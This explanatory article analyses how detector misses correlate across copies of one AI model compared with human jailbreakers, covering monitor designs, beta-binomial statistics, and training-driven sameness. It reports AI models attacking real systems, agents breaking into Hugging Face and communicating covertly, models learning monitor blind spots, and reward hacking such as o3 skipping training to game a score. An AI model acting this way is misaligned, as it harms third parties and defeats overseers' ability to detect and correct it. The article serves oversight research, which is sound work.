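# Correlated evasion by copies of one AI model, compared with diverse human attackers

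## Two kinds of adversary: human jailbreakers and the monitored model

Correlated evasion occurs when many attempts to get past one detector tend to succeed together because they share a cause. It matters in AI safety because companies that run large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) use automated detectors against two different adversaries. One is a person who wants dangerous help from a model and words the request to get past its safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak. The other is the model itself, which may act against the wishes of the people in charge of it and mislead them about what it has done. Anthropic, which makes Claude, makes the same distinction in an engineering article about its agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The article separates user misuse, where a user directs the agent to do something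 harmful, from model misbehavior, where the agent takes a harmful action that no one requested.

A misuse classifier is a filter that flags harmful requests or outputs from human users. A deception monitor reads a model's outputs, reasoning or internal activations for signs that the model is deceiving its overseers. The two work in similar ways, and in both cases the defence is uniform. A company runs copies of one classifier over all its users' conversations, so a jailbreak that works for one person will often work for others who try it.

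Chatbot users are mostly strangers to one another and differ in skill, and few of them know the jailbreak that the most skilled user has found. A deception monitor, by contrast, checks thousands of instances of one model at once, and they all share whatever that model learned in training.

### From input to action

A detector of either kind takes an input, computes a score, compares the score with a threshold, and triggers an action when the score is higher. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system of this sort that guards Anthropic's models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The input is the exchange: the user's request together with the model's response so far. A linear probe computes a first score at every token (a word or fragment of a word) of the response. The probe is a small formula over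 the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text:

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t collects the activations at token t, W and b are values that the researchers fit on labelled examples, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The system takes a running average of this score over tokens so that one odd token doesn't block a harmless answer. If the average passes a threshold, a fine-tuned language model that takes more compute to run also scores the exchange as a second classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the second classifier 0.45, and refuses if the result is too high.

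A deception monitor has a wider choice of inputs. It can read the model's actions, such as the messages it sends and the commands it runs, or its chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, considers monitoring the chain of thought potentially far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone, though its researchers worry that changes in training could make the method fragile. The monitor can also read activations, with a probe like the one above. The monitor's score may come from a formula or from a second language model that judges the first.

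Monitors also differ in when they review actions. The Indian Express describes a basic monitor from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which one AI system reviews each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. If the action looks harmful, the monitor pauses the run and calls in a human. Other monitors review transcripts hours or days later. METR listed several ways such a system can fail: the action may fall outside the monitoring criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade detection, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear it. Correlated evasion concerns actions that the monitor examined but failed to flag, although a gap in coverage can also affect every copy of a model at once.

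Deception is harder to label than misuse. An expert can check whether an answer contains usable weapons instructions, but showing that a model lied requires knowing what it believed. In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that models earlier researchers had trained to lie as tests often could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said. This makes earlier results on lie detectors, both good and bad, hard to interpret.

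### Detection rate and false-positive rate

Two numbers summarise a detector's performance: the detection rate, which is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are bad, and a detector flags 90 of them along with 99 of the 9,900 harmless cases. Its detection rate is 90%, its miss rate is 10%, and its false-positive rate is 1%. More than half of its 189 flags are mistakes, because harmless cases are so much more common. If the operator raises the threshold, the detector might flag 80 bad cases and 20 harmless ones. The false-positive rate would fall to about 0.2%, and the miss rate would double to 20%.

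Companies that serve millions of people set the threshold with this trade-off in mind. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations. They then ran the finished system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Those flags include correct ones, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure the detection rate, which has to be estimated using known attacks.

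### What is in service as of December 2026

AI companies routinely use misuse classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented the first version of the system above, which caused a 0.38% increase in refusals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that its generally released models ship with classifiers that read inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity. OpenAI's equivalent, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, starts with a light filter for dangerous topics and runs a more compute-intensive classifier only when the topic requires it.

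Monitoring of the models themselves grew quickly in the second half of 2026, after agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training and inference run involving tools. The new system runs activation classifiers on every token the model produces and passes suspicious cases to increasingly sophisticated automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

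OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, describes its layers of monitoring: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company also forwards a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, to look for what they missed. Frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, groups misuse and misalignment together as the risks to guard against once a model reaches outside customers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), from December, lists monitoring during training and deployment among the company's main ways of measuring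 alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

Anthropic has relied more on review after the fact. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which compares the three companies as of 30 October, reports that Anthropic monitors internal use with models weaker than the ones they watch, and samples only 0.2% of some traffic. In August Anthropic extended this offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also added a live classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment before the action runs. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* adds that Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Diario TI also reports that Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor on about a million coding-agent tasks and based a live monitor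 for its Gemini Spark agent on it. Most of the events the prototype flagged turned out to be misunderstandings or excess zeal by the agent.

This monitoring is partly deception detection. OpenAI's reviewer, which is in daily use, looks for signs of deception as well as unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Detectors built only to catch lies have a weaker record. Cooney and colleagues tested four of them. On models instructed to lie, all four did better as the models became more capable. On models with trained-in lies, every detector that read activations or output probabilities got sharply worse, while a judge that read the chain of thought kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. (Balanced accuracy averages the detection rate and the share of harmless cases left alone; the detector in the example above would score 0.945.) The test raised the judge's score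 somewhat by favouring beliefs that show up in written reasoning.

Some work on probes is more encouraging. *SynthDeception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, cites results in which probes caught deception and sabotage better than monitors that read only actions. The results come from evaluation environments, where the researchers know which cases are bad.

### What copies of a model have in common

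An instance is one running session of a model. To serve many sessions, a company loads the same weights, the billions of numbers set by training, onto many machines. All instances therefore share the same training history, skills, knowledge and tendencies. They differ in prompt (the instructions and the task), context (everything that has built up during the session, including the model's own earlier reasoning) and sampling. In sampling, the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each step, and the software uses these probabilities to draw one at random. What an instance works out during a session normally stays in its context and doesn't change the weights.

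The incidents in Anthropic's alignment assessment give a rough sense of how much copies of one model have in common. During cybersecurity tests with an internet connection left open by mistake, several Claude models gained access to real third-party systems. Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same test all attacked the same real target. These runs were discovered because they attacked, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the model attacks. Anthropic later measured a rate in a simulated replication, where Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time and two newer models roughly 30% of the time.

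Context and sampling account for some of the variation. During its incident, Mythos 5 kept asserting that it was in a simulation, but other instances, given single tool outputs from the same run without the history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. An internal research model broke off its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it continued the attack in most of the re-runs that Anthropic started from points in the same transcript. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also cautions that a replayed session may not repeat the misaligned action. Copies therefore share a set of probabilities. They tend to act alike in similar situations, but how often they do so depends on the model and the setting.

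### The argument for correlated misses

All instances of a model have the same weights, so they share its dispositions, meaning its tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. Suppose the model is disposed to deceive its overseers in some kind of situation, in a way that the monitor tends to miss. Because every instance shares this disposition and the company runs the same monitor over all of them, a deception that gets through once will tend to get through wherever the situation recurs. The monitor's misses will therefore tend to be correlated across instances.

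The best-supported link is that copies share a disposition, and the Mythos 5 replication suggests how strongly they can share it. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a behaviour into a model and then count how often it appears across many fresh sessions.

The claim that the disposition includes an evasion strategy is more open to dispute. A model can evade a monitor without intending to. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its incidents, yet its newer monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's justifications misled them. OpenAI observed that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around them. But a trick that one instance discovers mid-session is only in that instance's context, and other copies lack it unless training adds it to the weights or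 they receive it in a message. Training experiments are relevant to the first route, and the main real-world case of the second is the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of agents found a way to communicate.

In at least some documented deployments, copies of a model face more than one monitor. OpenAI uses several layers of monitoring, including a random 5% sample, so another layer may catch what one misses, and different workloads pass through different layers. In Anthropic's tests of its own monitors, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour that the offline ones missed in the Mythos 5 case. However, the Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that systems built on one model, or on models with similar training, tend to share blind spots, so adding more of them does not remove a flaw common to all. If this holds for monitors, several layers may give less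 protection than their number suggests. Studies of how often different monitors miss the same cases could test this.

When copies of a model share an evasion strategy, the degree to which the monitor's misses are correlated can vary. Differences in prompt, context and sampling weaken the correlation. A jailbreak that spreads among human users can also produce substantial correlation, so the comparison with people depends on how fast jailbreaks spread and how many attackers can use them. The detection rate does not measure this correlation. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases may miss the other 10% through scattered accidents, or because nearly every copy gets past it in one kind of situation.

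## How the same average detection rate can hide different risks

A probability model shows how much it matters whether a monitor's misses are scattered or clustered. Suppose copies of an AI model make n attempts at something a monitor should flag, and the monitor misses each attempt with an average probability of m. An attempt here is any bad case, whether or not the AI model intends to evade anything. With n = 1,000 and m = 1%, the monitor misses 10 attempts on average. That average stays at 10 however closely the misses are related, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But their relation affects how far the actual number can stray from 10.

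### How correlation widens the spread

Let X_i equal 1 if the monitor misses attempt i and 0 if it catches it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is m(1 − m) for each attempt, or 0.0099 in the example. The variance of the total is the sum of these n variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different attempts. There are n(n − 1) such pairs. If every pair has correlation ρ, each pair adds ρ·m(1 − m), so

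Var(number of misses) = n·m(1 − m) + n(n − 1)·ρ·m(1 − m) = n·m(1 − m)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori give the same formula for events that tend to happen together, such as loan defaults. If some pairs are more strongly correlated than others, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs.

In the example, n·m(1 − m) is 9.9. With ρ = 0, the bracket is 1 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3.1, so the monitor misses between 4 and 16 attempts in most runs of 1,000. With ρ = 0.1, the bracket is 100.9 and the standard deviation is about 32. With ρ = 1, the bracket is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 99, because the monitor misses all 1,000 attempts 1% of the time and none the other 99%.

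Once the monitor has missed one attempt, the chance that it misses another rises from m to m + ρ(1 − m). With m = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the chance rises from 1% to 10.9%.

Much weaker correlations still matter when there are many attempts. With ρ = 0.01, one miss raises the chance of another only from 1% to about 2%, which would be hard to notice in a small test. Yet the standard deviation of the number of misses in 1,000 attempts rises from 3.1 to 10.4, because the number of correlated pairs grows with the square of the number of attempts.

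For the same reason, a larger number of attempts doesn't average the uncertainty away. If a million attempts are independent, the share that the monitor misses has a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points. With ρ = 0.1 it is 3.1 percentage points, almost the same as for 1,000 attempts. (The bracket is also the factor by which correlation reduces the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would carry the same information.)

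### A shared strategy as a hidden common cause

The variance doesn't determine the chance of any particular outcome, such as no misses at all. Calculating that chance requires an assumption about where the correlation comes from. The simplest is that every copy has the same hidden miss rate, r, which is high if training gave the AI model a strategy that the monitor tends to miss and low otherwise. Once r is fixed, the attempts are independent, and the remaining differences between them come from prompts, context and sampling.

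The correlation appears because nobody knows r in advance. The monitor misses both of two attempts with probability r² for a given r, so on average with probability E[r²]. Subtracting m², the value for unrelated attempts, leaves the variance of r. Therefore

ρ = Var(r) / [m(1 − m)]

With m = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the hidden rate r has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. If r were known to be exactly 1%, its variance and ρ would both be zero.

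The idea comes from research on software reliability. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a model by Eckhardt and Lee to AI systems that write and check code. In the model, a builder's mistakes and a checker's oversights are independent within any given situation, but some situations are hard for both. The chance that a flaw escapes is then the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two rates across situations. When one monitor examines two copies of one AI model under the same hidden conditions, the two rates in Ghanem's formula are the same, so the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative.

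To calculate probabilities, we have to choose a distribution for r. A common choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, a and b. The number of misses then follows a beta-binomial distribution. Hisakado and colleagues describe an early use of the beta-binomial in studies of how many fetuses in a litter were affected by a toxic substance. Simpler distributions fitted those data poorly. Litter-mates share a mother, much as copies of an AI model share weights.

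The parameters follow from m and ρ: a = m(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − m)(1 − ρ)/ρ. In the example they are 0.09 and 8.91. The chance that the monitor misses nothing is a product of n terms,

(b/(a + b)) × ((b + 1)/(a + b + 1)) × … × ((b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1))

The first term, the chance of catching the first attempt, is 0.99. The second is slightly higher, at 0.991, because catching the first attempt makes a low r more likely. The terms keep rising, and the thousandth is 0.9999. Their product, the chance of catching all thousand attempts, is about 65%. If misses were independent, every term would be 0.99 and the product would be 0.004%.

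| 1,000 attempts, average miss rate 1% | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 (beta-binomial) | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 32 | 99 |
| Chance of no miss | 0.004% | 65% | 99% |
| Chance of 20 misses or more | 0.3% | 12% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 100 misses | practically 0 | 2.6% | 1% |
| Chance of missing all 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1% |

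The value 0.1 is an illustration, not a measurement. But even ρ = 0.01 raises the chance of no misses from 0.004% to about 9% under the beta-binomial model.

A trained model's weights are fixed, so its r in a given setting is fixed too, and the misses are independent given r. The correlation comes only from not knowing r. An operator who doesn't know r still has to plan for every value it might have, and ρ measures the spread of those values. Someone who trained many models in the same way and ran 1,000 copies of each would also see the spread directly, because some models would have no misses and others would have many.

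### Clean records and total failures

Correlation makes a perfect record much more likely without lowering the average miss rate. With ρ = 0.1, about two in three operators would see their monitor catch all 1,000 attempts. The misses would all fall on the remaining third, whose monitors would each miss about 29 attempts on average. With ρ = 1, a monitor that misses any attempt misses all 1,000.

Correlation can also create a real chance of missing all 1,000 attempts. That chance is 0.01^1000, or practically zero, if misses are independent, and 1% if ρ = 1. Between these extremes, it depends on the shape of the hidden miss rate's distribution as well as on ρ. Under the beta-binomial with ρ = 0.1, it is still practically zero, because a hidden miss rate close to 100% is so unlikely.

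Hisakado and colleagues compare several distributions with the same average and the same ρ, and find that their profiles differ drastically. One, which they call "binomial plus", combines ordinary scattered events with a small chance that everything happens at once. In the example, this means a 0.1% chance that the AI model has a strategy that always works, and otherwise scattered misses at a rate of 0.9%. A third possibility is a 9.2% chance that the AI model has a strategy that works 10.9% of the time, with the monitor otherwise missing nothing. The average is again 1% and ρ is again 0.1.

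| All with m = 1%, ρ = 0.1 and n = 1,000 | No miss | A third miss after two in a row | More than 100 misses | All 1,000 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 65% | 19% | 2.6% | practically 0 |
| A strategy that sometimes works | 91% | 10.9% | 7.4% | practically 0 |
| Binomial plus | 0.01% | 93% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three cases have the same standard deviation, about 32. An operator who knew the average miss rate and ρ would still not know whether to expect any misses, and could misjudge the chance of total failure by many orders of magnitude.

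The hidden rate isn't a strong assumption. Hisakado and colleagues cite a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti about sequences of yes-or-no events that could go on forever and whose order doesn't affect their probabilities. Any such sequence behaves as if a hidden rate were drawn first and the events then occurred independently at that rate. The beta curve, however, is chosen for convenience, and the second or third row of the table may better describe a monitor with a real blind spot.

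If the monitor misses every attempt, the company also never learns that there is a problem. Suppose the attempts come one after another and the company stops every copy as soon as the monitor catches an attempt. With independent misses, about 0.01 attempts get through on average before the first catch, since the monitor almost always catches the first attempt. With ρ = 1, the average stays at 10, because in the 1% of cases where the strategy exists, the monitor never catches an attempt and so the company never stops the copies.

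With ρ = 0.1, the result again depends on the shape of the distribution. The average is about 0.011 under the beta-binomial and about 1.0 under binomial plus, roughly ninety times as high. Nearly all of the difference comes from the one case in a thousand in which the monitor detects nothing. A company that reacts quickly can therefore prevent most of the harm from scattered misses, but it can't react to a failure that triggers no alert. Real reactions are also slower than this calculation assumes, and many copies running in parallel can make further attempts within OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts.

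### Diverse attackers and independent attackers

Diversity and independence are separate properties of a group of attackers, and they affect the spread in different ways. Differences in skill among human attackers don't explain why their successes are less correlated than those of copies.

Suppose that 1,000 people make one attempt each. Ten of them always get through, and the other 990 never do. The classifier misses exactly 10 attempts every time, so the standard deviation is zero. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) gives the general formula for independent attempts with different, known chances of success p_i and an average chance of m:

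Var(number of misses) = n·m(1 − m) − Σ(p_i − m)²

The more the attackers differ, the more the last term subtracts. For the ten experts and 990 novices it comes to 9.9, which cancels the first term. The paper also presents Wassily Hoeffding's theorem that, for a given average, the spread is widest when all the chances are equal. It compares this to survey sampling, where drawing people from each of several communities gives a steadier result than drawing the same number from a single group.

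In less extreme cases the reduction in variance is small. If 100 skilled people each succeed 10% of the time and the other 900 never do, the variance falls from 9.9 to 9.0 and the standard deviation from 3.1 to 3.0. The chance that no one succeeds also falls, from 0.004% to 0.003%. Known differences in skill can at most reduce the variance from 9.9 to zero, while a shared hidden cause can raise it to 9,900.

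The operator's uncertainty about who is skilled adds only limited variation to the number of successes. Suppose the 1,000 people are selected at random from a huge population in which 1% always succeed. The number of experts among them now varies, and the standard deviation returns to 3.1. It goes no higher because each person's skill is a separate draw, so learning that one person is an expert reveals nothing about the next. But when all copies share an unknown strategy, a single draw determines the outcome for all of them.

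Correlation therefore doesn't depend only on how similar the attackers are. If an operator knows that copies of a model get past the monitor exactly 1% of the time and differ only in random sampling, the monitor's misses are independent. But if someone publishes a jailbreak that anyone can copy, people with very different skills may all succeed on the same day, because their success depends on whether that one jailbreak works.

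Human attempts can also be correlated, because one person can make many of them. Suppose that ten people make 100 attempts each, and that each person has a 1% chance of having found a method that always works. The average is still 10 misses, but the standard deviation is about 31, nearly the same as for 1,000 attempts with ρ = 0.1. The chance of no misses is about 90%. An operator who treats the 1,000 attempts as coming from 1,000 separate attackers will badly underestimate the spread.

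*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) draws a similar distinction between the correlation of failures within one firm and the correlation across firms. An attack by an insider may bring down many systems in one firm but has little effect on others, so failures are strongly correlated within the firm and weakly correlated across firms. Worms that exploit a common operating system infect computers at firms all over the world. A person who repeats a private jailbreak resembles the insider, and a published jailbreak resembles the worm. A strategy in an AI model's weights also resembles the worm because it can affect every customer who uses that model, although it doesn't need to spread from one copy to the next.

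An evasion strategy shared by every copy of a model may work on only one kind of task. If 1% of tasks are of that kind and the operator assigns each of 1,000 copies a task independently, the monitor misses about 10 attempts, and the total varies little, as it would for any independent events. If the operator gives all 1,000 copies the same task, the monitor misses either every attempt or none. How strongly the misses are correlated therefore depends on how the operator assigns the work as well as on what the copies learned.

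### Three ways that misses can cause harm

How harm grows with the number of misses determines whether the wider spread makes a deployment more dangerous. If each scam message that gets past a filter costs its victim about the same amount, ten misses do ten times as much damage as one. The expected harm then depends only on the average number of misses, not on how correlated they are, as long as nobody reacts to the first catches. An operator that can handle a bad month as easily as a good one therefore has little reason to care about ρ.

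An operator with limited reserves has a reason to consider more than the average loss. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, give the example of an insurer with 200 policies, each with a 20% chance of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $40 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $5.7 million, so a total of $100 million is more than ten standard deviations above the expected amount.

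Böhme and colleagues then assume that one common event, such as the discovery of a flaw in widely used software, accounts for part of each policy's risk. When that part reaches 30%, the expected loss stays the same, but the insurer faces a real possibility of losing $100 million, more than twice what it would collect in premiums set at the expected loss.

Other harms need only one success, such as a copy sending its own weights to an outside server, or a person obtaining usable weapons instructions and passing them on. The risk of these harms depends on the chance of at least one miss. In the example, that chance is 99.996% with independent misses, 35% under the beta-binomial with ρ = 0.1, and 1% with ρ = 1. For a given average miss rate, correlation makes this kind of harm less likely. The monitor's miss rate would have to be about one in 100,000 to bring the chance down to 1% with independent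 misses.

A shared strategy is still a concern because the comparison holds the average miss rate fixed, and the training that gives a model a strategy may also raise that average. Suppose a monitor's scattered misses occur once in 100,000 attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, they create about a 1% risk of at least one miss. If there is also a 5% chance that the model has learned a strategy that always works, that alone creates a 5% risk, and improving the monitor against scattered errors won't reduce it.

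Correlation is most dangerous when harm requires many attacks to succeed at once. Suppose a system can tolerate up to 100 simultaneous misses, perhaps because other copies can redo the work. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, they will practically never exceed that limit. With ρ = 0.1, the chance of exceeding it is 2.6% under the beta-binomial and 7.4% if the AI model may have a strategy that sometimes works. With ρ = 1, the chance is only 1%.

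Perfect correlation is therefore worst when the harm requires nearly all attempts to succeed, but not always when it requires fewer. With an average of 10 misses, the chance of more than 100 can't exceed about 10%, and it comes closest to 10% when bad runs have just over 100 misses. Under perfect correlation, the same average comes from much rarer runs in which every attempt goes undetected. As a rough rule, correlation lowers the risk if the harm needs fewer successes than the average number, and raises it if the harm needs many more.

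*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) describes how several hospitals might use similar public data to build models that predict doses of a medicine, and all of them might then prescribe wrong doses at the same time. In the paper's experiments, different models predicted California house prices from the same data, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated, with correlations above 0.7 for some pairs. These errors came from different models on the same inputs, so the figures can't be used to estimate ρ for copies of one model facing a monitor. They show that errors can coincide even when systems don't have the same weights.

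Some safeguards rely on failures not coinciding. A company may have copies of a model check one another's work, so that sabotage succeeds only if enough of the checkers let it pass. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research on the dangers of correlated failure, in which similar agents reacted to the same information at the same time, passed on shared errors and oversaw one another badly. Layers of defence have the same weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 0.1 if they always fail together.

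For this kind of harm, human attackers and copies also differ in timing. If 1,000 unrelated people make their attempts over a month, the ten or so who succeed will be spread over many days, and the company can repair the damage from one attack before the next. But 1,000 copies that start the same task in the same minute, with a strategy that works, may succeed at about the same time.

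## How one learned strategy comes to be present in every copy

In the calculations above, every copy of an AI model has the same hidden miss rate. Much of that rate comes from training. Because all copies run on the same frozen weights, a behaviour that training made likely in one session is equally likely in every other session that starts the same way.

A model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader may be a second model or a program that runs tests. It can only reward what it checks, so if an attempt scores well through a shortcut that the grader doesn't detect, training makes the shortcut more likely too. Researchers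 call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

### How a rewarded strategy crowds out the others

Suppose a model chooses among a few strategies for one type of task. It uses strategy i with probability p_i and earns a reward of R_i, so its average reward is R̄ = Σ p_i·R_i. The probabilities come from internal scores θ_i, with p_i proportional to e^θ_i. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithms move the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, which gives

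change in θ_i ∝ p_i·(R_i − R̄)

Training makes a strategy more likely if its reward is above average. Its probability rises faster if the model already uses it often, because it is then rewarded more often.

The second effect can eliminate alternatives that work equally well. Suppose strategies A and B both earn a reward of 1, and C, which covers everything else, earns 0. Before training, the model uses A in 2% of attempts, B in 1% and C in 97%. By the time the rule has reduced C to 1%, A has risen to 97% and B to only about 2%. A ends up far ahead of B because the model used it more often before training.

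Suppose A and B are both harmful, and the monitor always catches A and always misses B. It then misses about 2% of this model's harmful attempts. If B had started at 2% and A at 1%, it would miss about 98%. A small difference before training, which the operator may never have measured, determines whether the monitor catches nearly all copies or very few.

A real model has no separate score for each strategy. Its weights affect many behaviours at once, and the algorithm estimates each change from a limited sample of attempts. Researchers still see the same tendency. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how training a language model for reward alone concentrates it on a small set of high-reward responses and suppresses others that are equally valid. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the goal of maximising average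 reward, and argues that other factors don't fully explain why it persists even when developers tune training carefully.

A common measure of the narrowing is entropy, −Σ p·log p, where p is the probability of each possible response. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same response and highest if all responses are equally likely. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the output distribution becomes sharply deterministic as training progresses.

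Developers can resist this by adding a bonus for entropy or a penalty for moving too far from the original model. However, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that these methods can make training unstable and limit how far the reward can rise. It also reviews several other proposed causes, including details of the training algorithm and model architecture, so researchers haven't settled on one explanation.

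### How alike the outputs of one model are

Most of the variety may be lost at a stage other than reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task and estimated how many of the 16 differed in meaning. The original model gave the equivalent of about 3.4 different answers, and the fully trained versions about 1.8. On a set of school maths problems, the figure fell to 1.3.

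In the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the original diversity, and reinforcement learning then restored 4 percentage points. In the version that answers directly, fine-tuning removed 38%, training on preferences between paired answers removed another 23 points, and reinforcement learning removed 5 more. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% on average. The researchers link the large first drop to the fine-tuning data, which came from only two other models.

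A shared strategy can therefore enter the weights through imitation as well as reward. The effect of reward also varied by task. On the school maths problems, the direct-answer version lost 37% of the original diversity during reinforcement learning, because the reward favoured the dominant correct method.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on one programming test. They measured the similarity of final answers, so their figures don't show how the models reached those answers. The models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

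Copies can share an approach without writing the same words. In the creative writing task, the reasoning version's vocabulary and phrasing became much more varied with training, while its stories became more alike in meaning. Two sessions that behave the same way may therefore produce transcripts with quite different wording.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes probably the best-known claim about sameness in language models. It reports heavy repetition both within and between models, based on 25 models that each answered open-ended prompts 50 times. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that evidence. The original paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time, for which it had reported two clusters of answers. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and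 the rest were spread over dozens of other images. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

Their other objection is to how the original paper measured convergence. The paper counted two answers as converging if they scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of text similarity. But between 20% and 32% of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they were about the same thing. Pairs in the original data passed the threshold two to three times as often as that, so some excess similarity remains after this correction. However, nobody collected answers from people, so the study can't show whether a thousand people given the same prompt would vary more than a thousand sessions of one model, which is the comparison that matters for human and AI attackers.

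If 80% of a model's copies used a strategy that the monitor misses and the other 20% did something it catches, the monitor would raise an alert almost immediately. So a shared strategy stays hidden only if nearly every copy uses it, or if the copies that don't use it do nothing the monitor would flag.

### From frozen weights to similar sessions

After training, copies differ only because of sampling, prompt and context. The operator partly controls sampling through a setting called temperature. When a model chooses between two tokens, the software raises the odds to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature. Odds of 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1 become about 59,000 to 1 at a temperature of 0.2. Low temperatures therefore make copies more alike than the weights alone would.

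A higher sampling temperature doesn't make copies behave independently. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance of being chosen at every step, two sessions would almost never produce the same 1,000 tokens, but both could still follow the same plan.

A strategy also has to carry over from training to the situations that copies meet in use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studied this in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its developers or users didn't want. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. The model could read in the prompt that a program would check only whether every task had an answer in the right format. One Claude model invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

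The researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four gamed their tasks more often afterwards, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training used maths and coding problems, so the tendency seems to have spread, though more weakly, beyond the kinds of task that produced it. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat before the training.

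These rates count how often a model gamed a task by any means, so they don't show whether two sessions chose the same trick. They also varied widely between settings for the same model, so a single rate for "the model" would hide most of this variation.

### The same model on the same task

How often a model cheats can vary widely between tasks. In a June 2025 study, METR found that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, cheated in 0.7% of runs on one suite of tasks but in every run of one task from RE-Bench, a separate benchmark of research engineering.

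That task asked o3 to make a training script run faster while producing almost the same trained model. The instructions explained how the score would be calculated and named the file containing the scoring code. o3 tended to look for ways to skip the training instead of speeding it up.

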